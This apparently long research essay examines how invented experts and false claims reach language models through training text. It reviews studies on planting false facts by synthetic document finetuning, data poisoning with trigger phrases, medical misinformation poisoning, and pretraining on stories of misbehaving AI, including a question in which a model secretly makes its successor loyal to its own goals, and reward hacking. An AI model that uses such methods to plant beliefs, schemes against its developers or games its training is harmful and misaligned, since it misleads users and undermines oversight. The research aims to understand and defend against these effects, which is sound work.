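Developers also deliberately train models on machine-written text. After pretraining its models on Dolma 3, Ai2 trained them on a further 100 billion tokens to improve particular skills. By the technical report's labels, about 58% of those tokens were synthetic. The synthetic text included multiple-choice questions that one model wrote from Reddit discussions and reading exercises that another wrote from Wikipedia. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that models improved when their training text was half synthetic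 and half ordinary web text.

Rewriting can separate a claim from its source. If a model turned the Oldcastle article into a quiz, one question might be what share of mid-sized manufacturers run AI agents, with 68% as the answer. Readers of the quiz couldn't tell that the figure came from an analyst who doesn't exist. A model can also add invented people, and one such person has turned up in other models' weights.

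In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied four models, the largest with 32 billion weights, that other researchers had finetuned on documents written by Claude Sonnet. There were five sets of documents, each treating different false claims as true. The subjects were cake baking, the approval of a drug, comments in computer code, an abortion vote in Kansas and Roman concrete.

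To find out what a model had learned, the researchers gave it almost nothing to continue: a blank, or a single word such as "The" or "In". They then amplified the difference between the finetuned model and the original. With their standard setting, the score of each possible next token is

(probability in the finetuned model)² / (probability in the original model).

Suppose the finetuned model gives "Elena" a probability of 4% and the original gives it 0.5%, while both give "city" 20%. "Elena" scores 0.04² / 0.005 = 0.32 and "city" scores 0.2² / 0.2 = 0.2, so the name ranks above a word that is five times as likely under the finetuned model. To keep the text sensible, the method uses only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the finetuned model's most probable token.

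The generated text contained many of the false claims, as intended. Dr Elena Rodriguez also appeared in all five subjects, as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug-approval committee, a chief technology officer, an analyst of the Kansas vote and a chemist who studied ancient materials. The researchers found her in the finetuning documents too.

| Subject | Documents naming Rodriguez | Generated texts naming Rodriguez |
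|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Claude repeatedly invented Rodriguez while writing the documents, though nobody had asked for her. Finetuning stored the name in the weights, and the researchers then extracted it. Brzozowski and colleagues believe they are the first to demonstrate this whole process. They then searched for her online, which led to Brzozowski and Chung's work on invented names across the web. An invented statistic may have entered the weights the same way, because "47%" kept appearing in the output on drug approval, code comments and Roman concrete.

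Rodriguez's frequency in the documents can't by itself explain the baking result, since she appeared in only one document in 200 but in about half of the generated texts. The percentages in the last column come from amplified text, so an ordinary user would probably see the name much less often.

The experiment shows that an invented name can reach a model's weights. It didn't test whether the models believed that Rodriguez existed, or whether her name made the false claims more convincing. Her name was also far easier to learn than it would be on the open web. In four of the five subjects, at least 24% of the documents named her, whereas the Oldcastle article would be one document among billions.

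### Looking for a name in a corpus

If a corpus is public, anyone with the right tools can check whether Oldcastle is in it. Infini-gram, a search engine for such collections, counts exact matches for a phrase. It uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Ai2's OlmoTrace takes a model's answer and finds matching passages in the training data, as VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* describes.

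In its launch post, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises "full traceability" to the training data, but a match between an answer and that data shows only that the words were there, not that they caused the answer. An exact search can also miss a lot. Searching for "Maren Oldcastle" would find every page with her full name but would miss pages that say "about two-thirds of mid-sized factories" without naming anyone.

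A stronger test would compare a model before and after it trained on the article. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announces five small models with their training data and 1,707 versions saved at different points in training. These make the test more practical because a researcher could look for when a name became more likely.

For closed models, outsiders have to infer what was in the training text. They could turn off web search and ask the model who Maren Oldcastle is. If it mentioned Tessaly Ridge and 68%, it had almost certainly trained on the article or something based on it, because it would be extremely unlikely to produce that combination by chance. Naming Elena Vasquez as an expert would be much weaker evidence, since models often produce that name without having trained on text about her. If the model couldn't identify Oldcastle, that would prove little, because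 models can't reproduce everything in their training text.

Researchers have developed more systematic tests, known as membership inference, to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. To measure how well these tests work, they need open models, whose training data they can check. The method that found Elena Rodriguez also needs detailed token probabilities from both the original and the finetuned model, so it can't work on a system that hides them.

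### When a page changes after the crawl

Suppose the trade website corrects the Oldcastle article in September 2024 and Common Crawl visits again in October. Ai2 kept the most recently crawled version in each group of near copies, so if the correction changed only a sentence or two, the corrected version would replace the old one.

The same rule can bring the error back. If Common Crawl visited one of the other four sites a week later and found the uncorrected article, the pipeline would keep that copy as the newest and discard the correction. If the editor had instead rewritten most of the article, the two versions might no longer count as near copies, and the pipeline would then keep both.

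If the page is deleted rather than corrected, a later scan has nothing to replace the old copy with. A correction made after December 2024 is too late for Dolma 3. If a model has already trained on the page, the developer would have to clean the corpus and train again, or update the model some other way.

### Filters that would help

Developers could accept text only from a list of trusted sources. This would exclude most content farms, but also much of the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. The top group, which includes Harvard and the Financial Times, held only 2.7% of pages, and 11.6% of those pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Almost any such list would include the BBC and the Guardian, which both quoted Barbara Santini.

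A simpler method is to train only on text from before a cut-off date. Text from before late 2022 contains very little AI writing, and according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), DCLM's pool of pages from before 2023 probably contains only a small amount. But a model trained this way would know almost nothing about modern AI unless it could search the web, and searching would bring invented experts into its context. The cut-off also would not remove older fabrications such as Mencken's bathtub and Drew Cloud.

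AI-text detectors could remove machine-written sites without discarding everything recent. He and Govindan's site-level method makes few errors, but it could classify only 9% of the nearly 1.3 million sites they started with, because the others had too few suitable pages. A proprietary detector that recognises text from newer models would cost over 300 times as much to run. Any such filter would also remove accurate articles written with AI.

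Checking the quoted people directly would address the actual problem, but it would be expensive. At a tenth of a cent per page, an automated check of Dolma 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web pages would cost nearly $10 million. The check would also have to look people up on the web, where dozens of clippings could have made Santini seem credible.

It would take much less work to search a corpus for names that journalists have already exposed as fake, such as those on Press Gazette's list. Some matches would refer to real people with the same name, and others would be the articles that exposed the fakes, so deleting every match would be a mistake. But there would be few enough matches for a person or a model to read, and a developer could then remove the false articles and keep the reports about them.

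## What a model learns from an attributed claim in training

Suppose the Oldcastle article passes the filters and enters a corpus. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the figure that follows "Maren Oldcastle, chief analyst at Tessaly Ridge, said that", whether or not Oldcastle exists. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "sixty" a 1% chance, the loss on that token is about 4.6. If a change to the weights raises the chance to 10%, the loss falls to about 2.3.

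A model trained on text in which Oldcastle says that 68% of mid-sized manufacturers run AI agents may learn the figure as fact, or only that Oldcastle said it. In the second case, "68%" becomes more probable after "Oldcastle said that" but not after "The share of mid-sized manufacturers that run AI agents is".

The article alone doesn't train the model to distinguish the claim from the report that Oldcastle made it. The article's loss covers only its own words, and making 68% likely everywhere lowers that loss just as much as making it likely only after Oldcastle's name, so the model has to learn the distinction from other documents. If the corpus also contains a survey that puts the share at 20%, a model that predicts 68% everywhere will do badly on the survey, and tying 68% to Oldcastle will reduce its loss. If no other document mentions the subject, tying the figure to Oldcastle brings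 no further reduction.

Word order matters too. News articles often give a quotation before naming the speaker. These models predict text from left to right, so in such an article they have to predict any figure in the quotation before processing the speaker's name.

A model can learn to track who is speaking if doing so helps it predict the training data. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes a tiny model that researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic equations from made-up agents, some of whom were right more often than others. The equations were meant to imitate a corpus that mixes sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. If the data included a recognisable group of mostly truthful agents, the model gave correct answers a higher probability when the agent was more truthful. Without such a group, the results varied widely.

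### Planting a false fact

Arithmetic is very different from an article about factories. The most detailed evidence on ordinary prose comes from Slocum and colleagues, who used synthetic document finetuning to plant false facts in a large model and then measured how firmly they took hold.

For each false fact, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and criticised and revised the drafts.

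The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put the same short marker in front of every synthetic document and left the marker out of the loss. Without these two precautions, the finetuned models brought up the planted subject too readily in unrelated conversations.

Finally, they finetuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, usually on one false fact at a time. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

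The main experiments covered 24 facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed it |
| Events before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48% |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
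| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The results for the most recent events are the hardest to interpret. The researchers chose surprising real events and planted false claims that they hadn't happened, so the original model often favored the false version before finetuning.

For comparison, the researchers tried two other ways of planting the same facts. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts) and used the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another.

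### How the researchers tested belief

One of the egregious claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model could learn to recite this and still set an oven to 350°F, so the researchers used tasks that depended on the temperature but didn't ask for it. They asked for smart oven software, heat-safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude then judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers dropped answers it called ambiguous, so the published rates cover only the clear ones.

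Next they challenged the model on the planted fact. In one prompt, they told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the planted fact was true. In the longest challenge, Claude argued against the fact for four turns.

They also used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They trained the probes to separate true from false statements on unrelated subjects, such as whether a named thing was a company or a plant, then applied them to the planted facts.

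Synthetic document finetuning did well on all these tests, except with many of the egregious facts. The finetuned models used the false claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the claims, and they usually defended them when challenged. System prompts worked about as well on the practical tasks but often failed when the model was challenged. AlphaEdit rarely produced a belief that the model applied elsewhere.

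Kansas voters actually rejected the abortion amendment. When the researchers warned the finetuned model that it had learned something false, it still said the amendment had passed 52% to 48%. In the debate, it explained the narrow win by high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the invented account. The model that had received the same story in a system prompt gave the correct result after the warning.

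Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, to reason longer and more critically, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through at most about 10% of the time.

When a claim contradicted basic knowledge, whether the model believed it depended more on how the researchers asked. The model that had learned the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

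The standard probes classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims planted in it, and probes trained specifically to tell false from true across many subjects. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

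Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that a finetuned model may only be playing a part, and adds that checking whether such finetuning has worked is as hard as checking any other belief of a model. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. A model they told to pretend that false claims were true gave up many of the more plausible ones when a wrong answer would cause real harm, while the finetuned models kept to them. The finetuned models might still drop these claims in a setting that nobody tested.

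*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes one such failure, in which the same Llama model was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from misbehaving more widely if it later learned to reward hack, but they didn't prevent this. A planted claim can therefore shape a model's answers without shaping how it generalises from later training.

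### When the expert is invented too

One of the subtle facts was attributed to an invented expert, Dr Elena Marconi. According to the planted description, she discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The description also cited brain scans by a Dr James Chen at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had supposedly become 23% more accurate.

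The researchers asked the finetuned model to improve an underperforming trading algorithm. They mentioned that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain levels, but they didn't mention Marconi. The model cited "Dr. Elena Marconi's 2018 research" as a foundation for its plan and wrote code based on the theory. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, it recommended them and cited Marconi, Chen and the hedge fund.

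The model had therefore learned both the claim and its attribution. It could name Marconi as the source, but it also treated the discovery as real when it gave advice. Marconi's name, like Elena Rodriguez's, was easy to learn because she was part of the description behind every document in the set.

These answers don't show whether Marconi's name and title made the claim easier to plant. To test that, Slocum and colleagues took their finished documents and had Claude revise them in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

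- One version replaced the fictional people and institutions with famous, credible ones.
- Another used believable fictional people and institutions.
- Another removed all affiliations and signs of credibility.
- The last kept the sources but put the technical language into lay terms.

The researchers then finetuned on each version and repeated the belief tests. Famous names, fictional names and no names produced about the same degree of belief. Lay language lowered belief on some tests, especially one in which the model read full technical descriptions of the true and false worlds and judged which was more likely. The researchers were cautious about explaining this drop, because the lay rewrites changed more of each document and often made it generic.

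Other features of the documents mattered much more. In another experiment, the researchers began with poor drafts that contradicted the planted description in places, supported it only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the drafts consistent with the description, or having them state it more directly, substantially raised the model's belief in it. Making them look more realistic had a much smaller effect.

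The researchers also varied how many different prompts produced the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. When every document was a paraphrase of the original description, the model could still answer direct questions about the fact, but it applied the fact much less in practical tasks and estimates than a model trained on varied documents did. Rewordings of one press release might therefore teach a model to repeat the 68% figure, while a manual, an interview and a budget that all assume the figure might teach the model to use it.

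The large number of documents may weaken the finding about names. Suppose a reader starts out 20% sure of a claim and gives each document a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, which makes it almost no evidence. If the reader wrongly treats 1,000 such documents as independent, the ratios multiply to about 21,000, and the reader ends up more than 99.9% sure. Weak trust in each source would then look the same as strong trust.

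A ceiling effect doesn't seem to fully explain the results, though. The test comparing the true and false worlds was hard enough to show a drop when the researchers removed the technical language, and names made no difference there either. Slocum and colleagues concluded that, at least in their setting, models don't update strongly on who is making a claim.

### When the document says it is false

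A clear warning might make a difference even if a missing expert does not. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also summarised the planted story and identified the untrue parts. A third called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

The warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings and recognised that the documents were false, but training on the text still changed their beliefs.

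A model with the whole document in its context can use a warning to judge it. In training, the warning is just more text before the words the model has to predict, and it doesn't change those words.

One kind of instruction did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt listing the false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the false facts. Their explanation is that the training changed a role the model could play but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction helped only partly when it was at the top of a document instead of in a conversation.

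The result doesn't show that articles exposing invented experts teach models the false claims they repeat, though it might lead a developer to worry about this. The documents in this experiment contained a brief warning followed by a long argument for the planted claim. An article that explains throughout why Oldcastle's figure is unsupported would give the model quite different words to predict.

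### How a model can learn to trust a source

The source did make a difference in a smaller and more artificial experiment. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave a model repeated evidence that one source was reliable and another was not, then checked what it later learned from each.

The sources were tags made of six random characters, so the model couldn't know anything about them from its earlier training. Each tag introduced definitions that linked a made-up alias to a famous person. For example, a definition might consist of a tag, the alias "xyz" and the name Cleopatra.

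The first stage of finetuning mixed definitions of aliases with questions and answers about those aliases. The answers fitted definitions that had the reliable tag and never fitted definitions that had the unreliable tag. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, a question about what "xyz" did had the answer "Queen", but if a definition with the unreliable tag identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about "abc" did not fit Socrates. The definitions and the questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them across the training data.

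The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked the model questions about these aliases. It answered more questions correctly for aliases introduced with the reliable tag, so it had not treated the two tags alike. The main experiment used Pythia, a research model with 2.8 billion weights, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

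The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call it implicit because it arose from ordinary training, without a special procedure. The effect was small but statistically clear. It was larger when the tags were better guides to accuracy, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with more natural labels. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. Other text in the finetuning data agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. For chatbots that only the two outlets had described, the models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as cases in which a model infers a source's reliability from earlier training data.

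Even in the first stage, where the unreliable tag was always wrong, the model learned some of the definitions it marked and scored slightly worse than it did with no definitions. The tags affected learning most when they came before the famous name, and on one test the effect disappeared when they came last. This fits the earlier point about quotations that come before the speaker's name, although aliases are much simpler than news prose.

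The oddest result was that the model learned more from a third, unknown tag, first used in the second stage, than from the reliable one, when tested with direct questions about who was behind each alias. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. If the result holds up, a model can learn from a source without first having evidence that the source is good. Oldcastle, who appears in a single article, would be much like that unknown tag.

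### Why the results may be compatible

In the tag experiment, the model made worse predictions if it ignored the source, because other text kept contradicting the definitions that carried the unreliable tag. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every synthetic document supported the same false claim, whichever people it cited, so famous names were never better guides than invented ones. A model can learn to discount a source marker only if the marker predicts falsehood in its training data.

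The failure of the warnings is harder to explain this way. Llama must have learned what "this is false" means from web text, and it used that knowledge when the researchers asked about the documents. Besides understanding a warning, a model may need training in which believing such documents leads to worse predictions, as happened with the unreliable tag. That explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it, because the two used different models and very different text.

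Some signals do seem to affect learning without special training. *Formality is Favored* (2024) describes an experiment in which models were given conflicting biographies of fictional people, written in different styles, and favoured the facts in the more formal text. Slocum and colleagues' result on lay language is consistent with this. If models do favour formal text, the polished, technical prose that tends to accompany an invented analyst may do more than the analyst's name to make a model learn the claim.

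Pretraining also seems to teach models the reputations of well-known outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that process images and text, and found that the credibility they gave eight news outlets correlated with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sites. The match had clear errors, and the ratings are disputed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that source labels in prompts sway models. This shows that models can use reputations when they answer, but not that a reputation changes what a model learns from articles it trains on later.

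A model would have difficulty learning whether to trust an invented expert. Oldcastle has no record for a model to learn from. A name such as Elena Vasquez appears much more often, but a model could learn to distrust it only if other text contradicted the claims attributed to it. Much of what invented experts say is bland or true. Barbara Santini's remark about inkblots, for example, would probably have made her seem more reliable to a model.

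The obvious test would be to finetune a model on documents in which real and invented experts contradict each other, and vary how often each group is right. Researchers could then check whether the model learned to discount invented experts it had not met before.

### From finetuning to pretraining

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, half the finetuning documents supported one false claim. A single article in a pretraining corpus will normally influence a model far less.

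Whether the effect of sources would grow or shrink is less obvious. A corpus contains many conflicting claims, so pretraining gives a model more chances to learn which kinds of source are reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found their effect in models they trained from scratch, and it was larger in bigger models. But most people named in a corpus appear too rarely for a model to learn much about their accuracy. Source credibility could therefore matter more in pretraining than Slocum and colleagues found, but mainly for well-known outlets and recognisable styles.

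Some researchers now add synthetic documents during pretraining or just after it, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes. They have mostly done this to give models the values developers want, but the same method could test how invented experts affect models under more realistic conditions.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Pythia dates from 2023 and Llama 3.3 from 2024. Current models are much better at spotting suspicious text, but greater ability has not so far made planted facts less effective. Slocum and colleagues tried models from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones believed the false claims as much as the smaller ones, or more. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning, and then planted a fact. The model believed the fact just as strongly as it did without that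 training.

### Keeping the source attached

Developers can add the source to the training text instead of relying on a model to work out which sources to trust. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model cite the training document its answer came from.

The researchers generated 100,000 short documents from biographies of fictional people and gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of each person's surname. For example, a document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then continued pretraining an existing model on these documents. In different versions, the identifier came at the start of the document, at the end, or after every sentence.

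Next they finetuned the model, using only some of the documents, to answer questions and give the right identifier. They then tested whether it could also cite the other documents. It did reasonably well, and the training had little effect on its general ability to predict text. But the model needed to see the same facts in several arrangements, so the researchers made extra copies of each document with the sentences shuffled. The documents were also much tidier than the web, because each fact appeared in exactly one of them.

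If this worked on a full corpus, a model that gave the 68% figure could cite the trade website's article, and a user could look for Oldcastle. The citation would show where the model had learned the figure, but not whether it was right. Choosing one document to cite would be harder if five sites had published the quotation.

A simpler method puts information about the source in front of each document. If M is a label such as a web address, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's tokens, the loss becomes

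loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The sum covers every token in the document, and M is available from the first one, so the model can use the website to predict a quotation even when the quotation comes before the speaker's name. It can also learn that a claim is common on one kind of site without making the claim equally likely everywhere.

Developers mainly use such labels to train models faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed labels, such as full web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, could perform as well after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without them did after 100 billion. Broad categories made no noticeable difference. The test questions had a blank label in place of a source, so the benefit didn't depend on telling the model which source to use.

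At least one openly available model was trained with this method. According to its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers put a label before each pretraining text giving its content type, language, domain and source. At first the model had to predict the label as well as the text. Later the developers left the label out of the loss because they assumed the model had already learned to use it.

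Neither work presents the labels as a defence against false claims. A model that has learned to connect 68% with the trade website's address might still give the figure when a user asks about manufacturers without mentioning a source. Developers would have to test its answers when the label is missing, and perhaps train it to be more cautious about claims that appeared only on unreliable sites in its training data.

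Some evidence suggests that a model gives up a belief more easily when the belief is tied to other text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on synthetic documents with the false fact stated in a system prompt, so that the model learns to believe whatever the prompt says. This training produced more belief than an ordinary prompt did, but the models dropped the false facts more easily when challenged than models with standard synthetic document finetuning. The comparison is inexact because the new method used 200 to 500 documents for each fact and the standard one used 10,000.

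Publisher labels also share a weakness with lists of trusted sites, because both treat everything from one publisher alike. A model trained on text labeled with web addresses would have learned Santini's remarks under the same label as the BBC's best reporting.

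## How many documents it takes, and what text about AI does

The Oldcastle article is one page with a few copies. Slocum and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents to plant a false fact, though they also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000. False beliefs typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens at about 500 tokens per document.

The number of documents needed depended on the claim. With 10,000, the models readily asserted the more plausible falsehoods, but their belief in the egregious ones kept growing with more documents. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions partly predicted which claims the models would come to believe. On most tests, it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. Oldcastle's 68% isn't absurd, and few pages are likely to contradict it, so it would probably be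 one of the easier claims to plant.

A smaller set of documents can also work if the model trains on it repeatedly. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, belief in the plausible claims held up. But belief in an egregious claim about code comments fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents, each used about 20 times, replaced 40,000 used once.

These counts come from finetuning and may not carry over to pretraining. The studies that added small amounts of false or harmful text to a pretraining corpus did not measure belief in a single claim.

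### A trigger is not a belief

The best-known figure is 250 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Their training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

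The larger models trained on more text, so the same 250 documents made up a smaller share of it, about one token in 620,000 for the largest model. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet affecting it didn't take more of the added documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and also in finetuning.

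The trigger-phrase result does not show that 250 articles could make any model believe Oldcastle's figure. A trigger phrase is unusually easy to learn about because it hardly appears elsewhere in the corpus, so almost no other text trains the model to predict something different after it. The researchers also wanted the behaviour to appear only after the trigger, whereas a belief has to affect answers in many settings.

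The name "Maren Oldcastle" is itself a rare phrase, so the experiment may be relevant to attributions. If 250 pages paired her name with the figure 68%, a model might well learn that she gave the figure without treating it as fact. This is an inference, because Souly and colleagues didn't test names or facts.

What a model learns this way can also fade. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. The researchers didn't test whether their triggers would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

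### Harmful medical articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary false claims in a *Nature Medicine* paper, which PSNet summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They added machine-written medical falsehoods to the Pile, a widely used training corpus, and checked what models trained on it wrote.

In one test, a research team at the hospital system NYU Langone replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. NYU Langone says the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the problem. In a simulation, the team caught 91.9% of the harmful material with a program that compared a model's output with a database of established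 medical relationships.

The 2,000 articles match the bottom of Slocum and colleagues' range, and both studies' documents average 500 tokens. But the two studies measured different things. A model can give bad vaccine advice slightly more often without holding firmly to any particular falsehood, and the medical figure doesn't measure how the model responds when challenged.

One of the team's examples was a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A fabricated study contains both a false claim and a false source for it. The published figures don't separate the effects of the two, so they can't show whether the fake source did more damage than the claim would have done alone.

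### Fifty experts in a very large corpus

Suppose 50 invented experts appear in 1,000 news stories, roughly the scale of the list Press Gazette published. That is an average of 20 stories each. If a story has 1,000 tokens, each expert appears in 20,000 tokens of text, most of it about something else.

The experts also say different things in different stories. A fictional gardener might recommend a rose fertiliser in one and a slug trap in another, so no single tip appears in anywhere near 2,000 documents. Only the name, job title and company repeat. A model is therefore more likely to learn that the gardener exists than to learn any of the advice.

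Now suppose that all 1,000 stories are about Oldcastle's figure and repeat it throughout. They contain one million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the size of Ai2's Dolma 3, their share is

1,000,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 15,000,000.

| Case | Documents | Share of training text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, finetuning | 2,000 to 10,000 | Half the documents | Belief in a false claim |
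| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 1 token in 620,000 | Gibberish after a trigger |
| The *Nature Medicine* study | 2,000 | 1 token in 100,000 | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Oldcastle in every story | 1,000 | 1 token in 15 million | Unknown |

The Oldcastle share is 150 times smaller than the one in the medical study, but the trigger experiments suggest that the share may be the wrong measure of risk. When Souly and colleagues enlarged the corpus, the extra text didn't contradict the documents they had planted. Whether a larger corpus would dilute Oldcastle's figure probably depends on how much of the extra text gives a different figure.

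Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work by Kang and Choi suggesting that models choose between conflicting claims according to how often each appears. Suppose 1,000 articles say that 68% of manufacturers use agents, and 9,000 say that 20% do. A model that followed frequency alone would give 68% a probability of 10%. If no other article gave a figure, the model would nearly always say 68%, provided it had learned the figure. Real models don't follow frequency this exactly, but they should be most likely to repeat a false number when it concerns a new, narrow subject that nobody else has measured.

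Rewritten versions on other sites would also add to the number of documents, because they aren't removed as duplicates. A developer might also repeat the stories. If all 1,000 appeared seven times, as the top pages did in Ai2's example, their share would rise to about one token in two million.

The stage of training may matter even more. Ai2 used 100 billion tokens after pretraining. One million tokens about Oldcastle would be one in 100,000 of those, the same share as in the medical study, and the model would have less training left in which to forget them. But developers choose late-stage text more carefully, so an ordinary trade article would be unlikely to get in unless a model had first rewritten it.

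### When the model is part of the subject

Suppose Oldcastle also says, "AI agents routinely hide their mistakes from managers." A model trained on this sentence might repeat it to users, as it might repeat a figure about factories. But the sentence also describes the role the model will later play. If most AI systems in its training text are deceptive, the model may predict deception when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people a system is supposed to serve.

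Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* on four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline used ordinary web text. The filtered version left out documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human characters, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's synthetic documents were about AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's were about AI systems that behaved well.

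The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals.

For 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar material about AI safety, the synthetic documents described matching situations. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, within the range at which Slocum and colleagues' false beliefs emerged. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The models chose the bad option at these rates:

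| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 51% may reflect a lack of preference more than a preference for misbehaviour. The extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtered model's lower rates are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, though the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing.

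Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training in conversation, instruction-following and safety. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the baseline 34%. The model with bad examples now did better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

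Before the conversational training, the synthetic documents had a larger effect on the model's choices the later the researchers added them. Some late additions of bad examples also left the model more misaligned after that training. Adding good examples only in the last 1% or so of the original training took about a tenth as much synthetic text and worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After the conversational training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout.

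These were fairly small models answering two-option questions. Tice and colleagues also didn't have the resources to train each version several times, so nobody knows how much two models with the same training text would differ by chance.

### Whether the effect lasts

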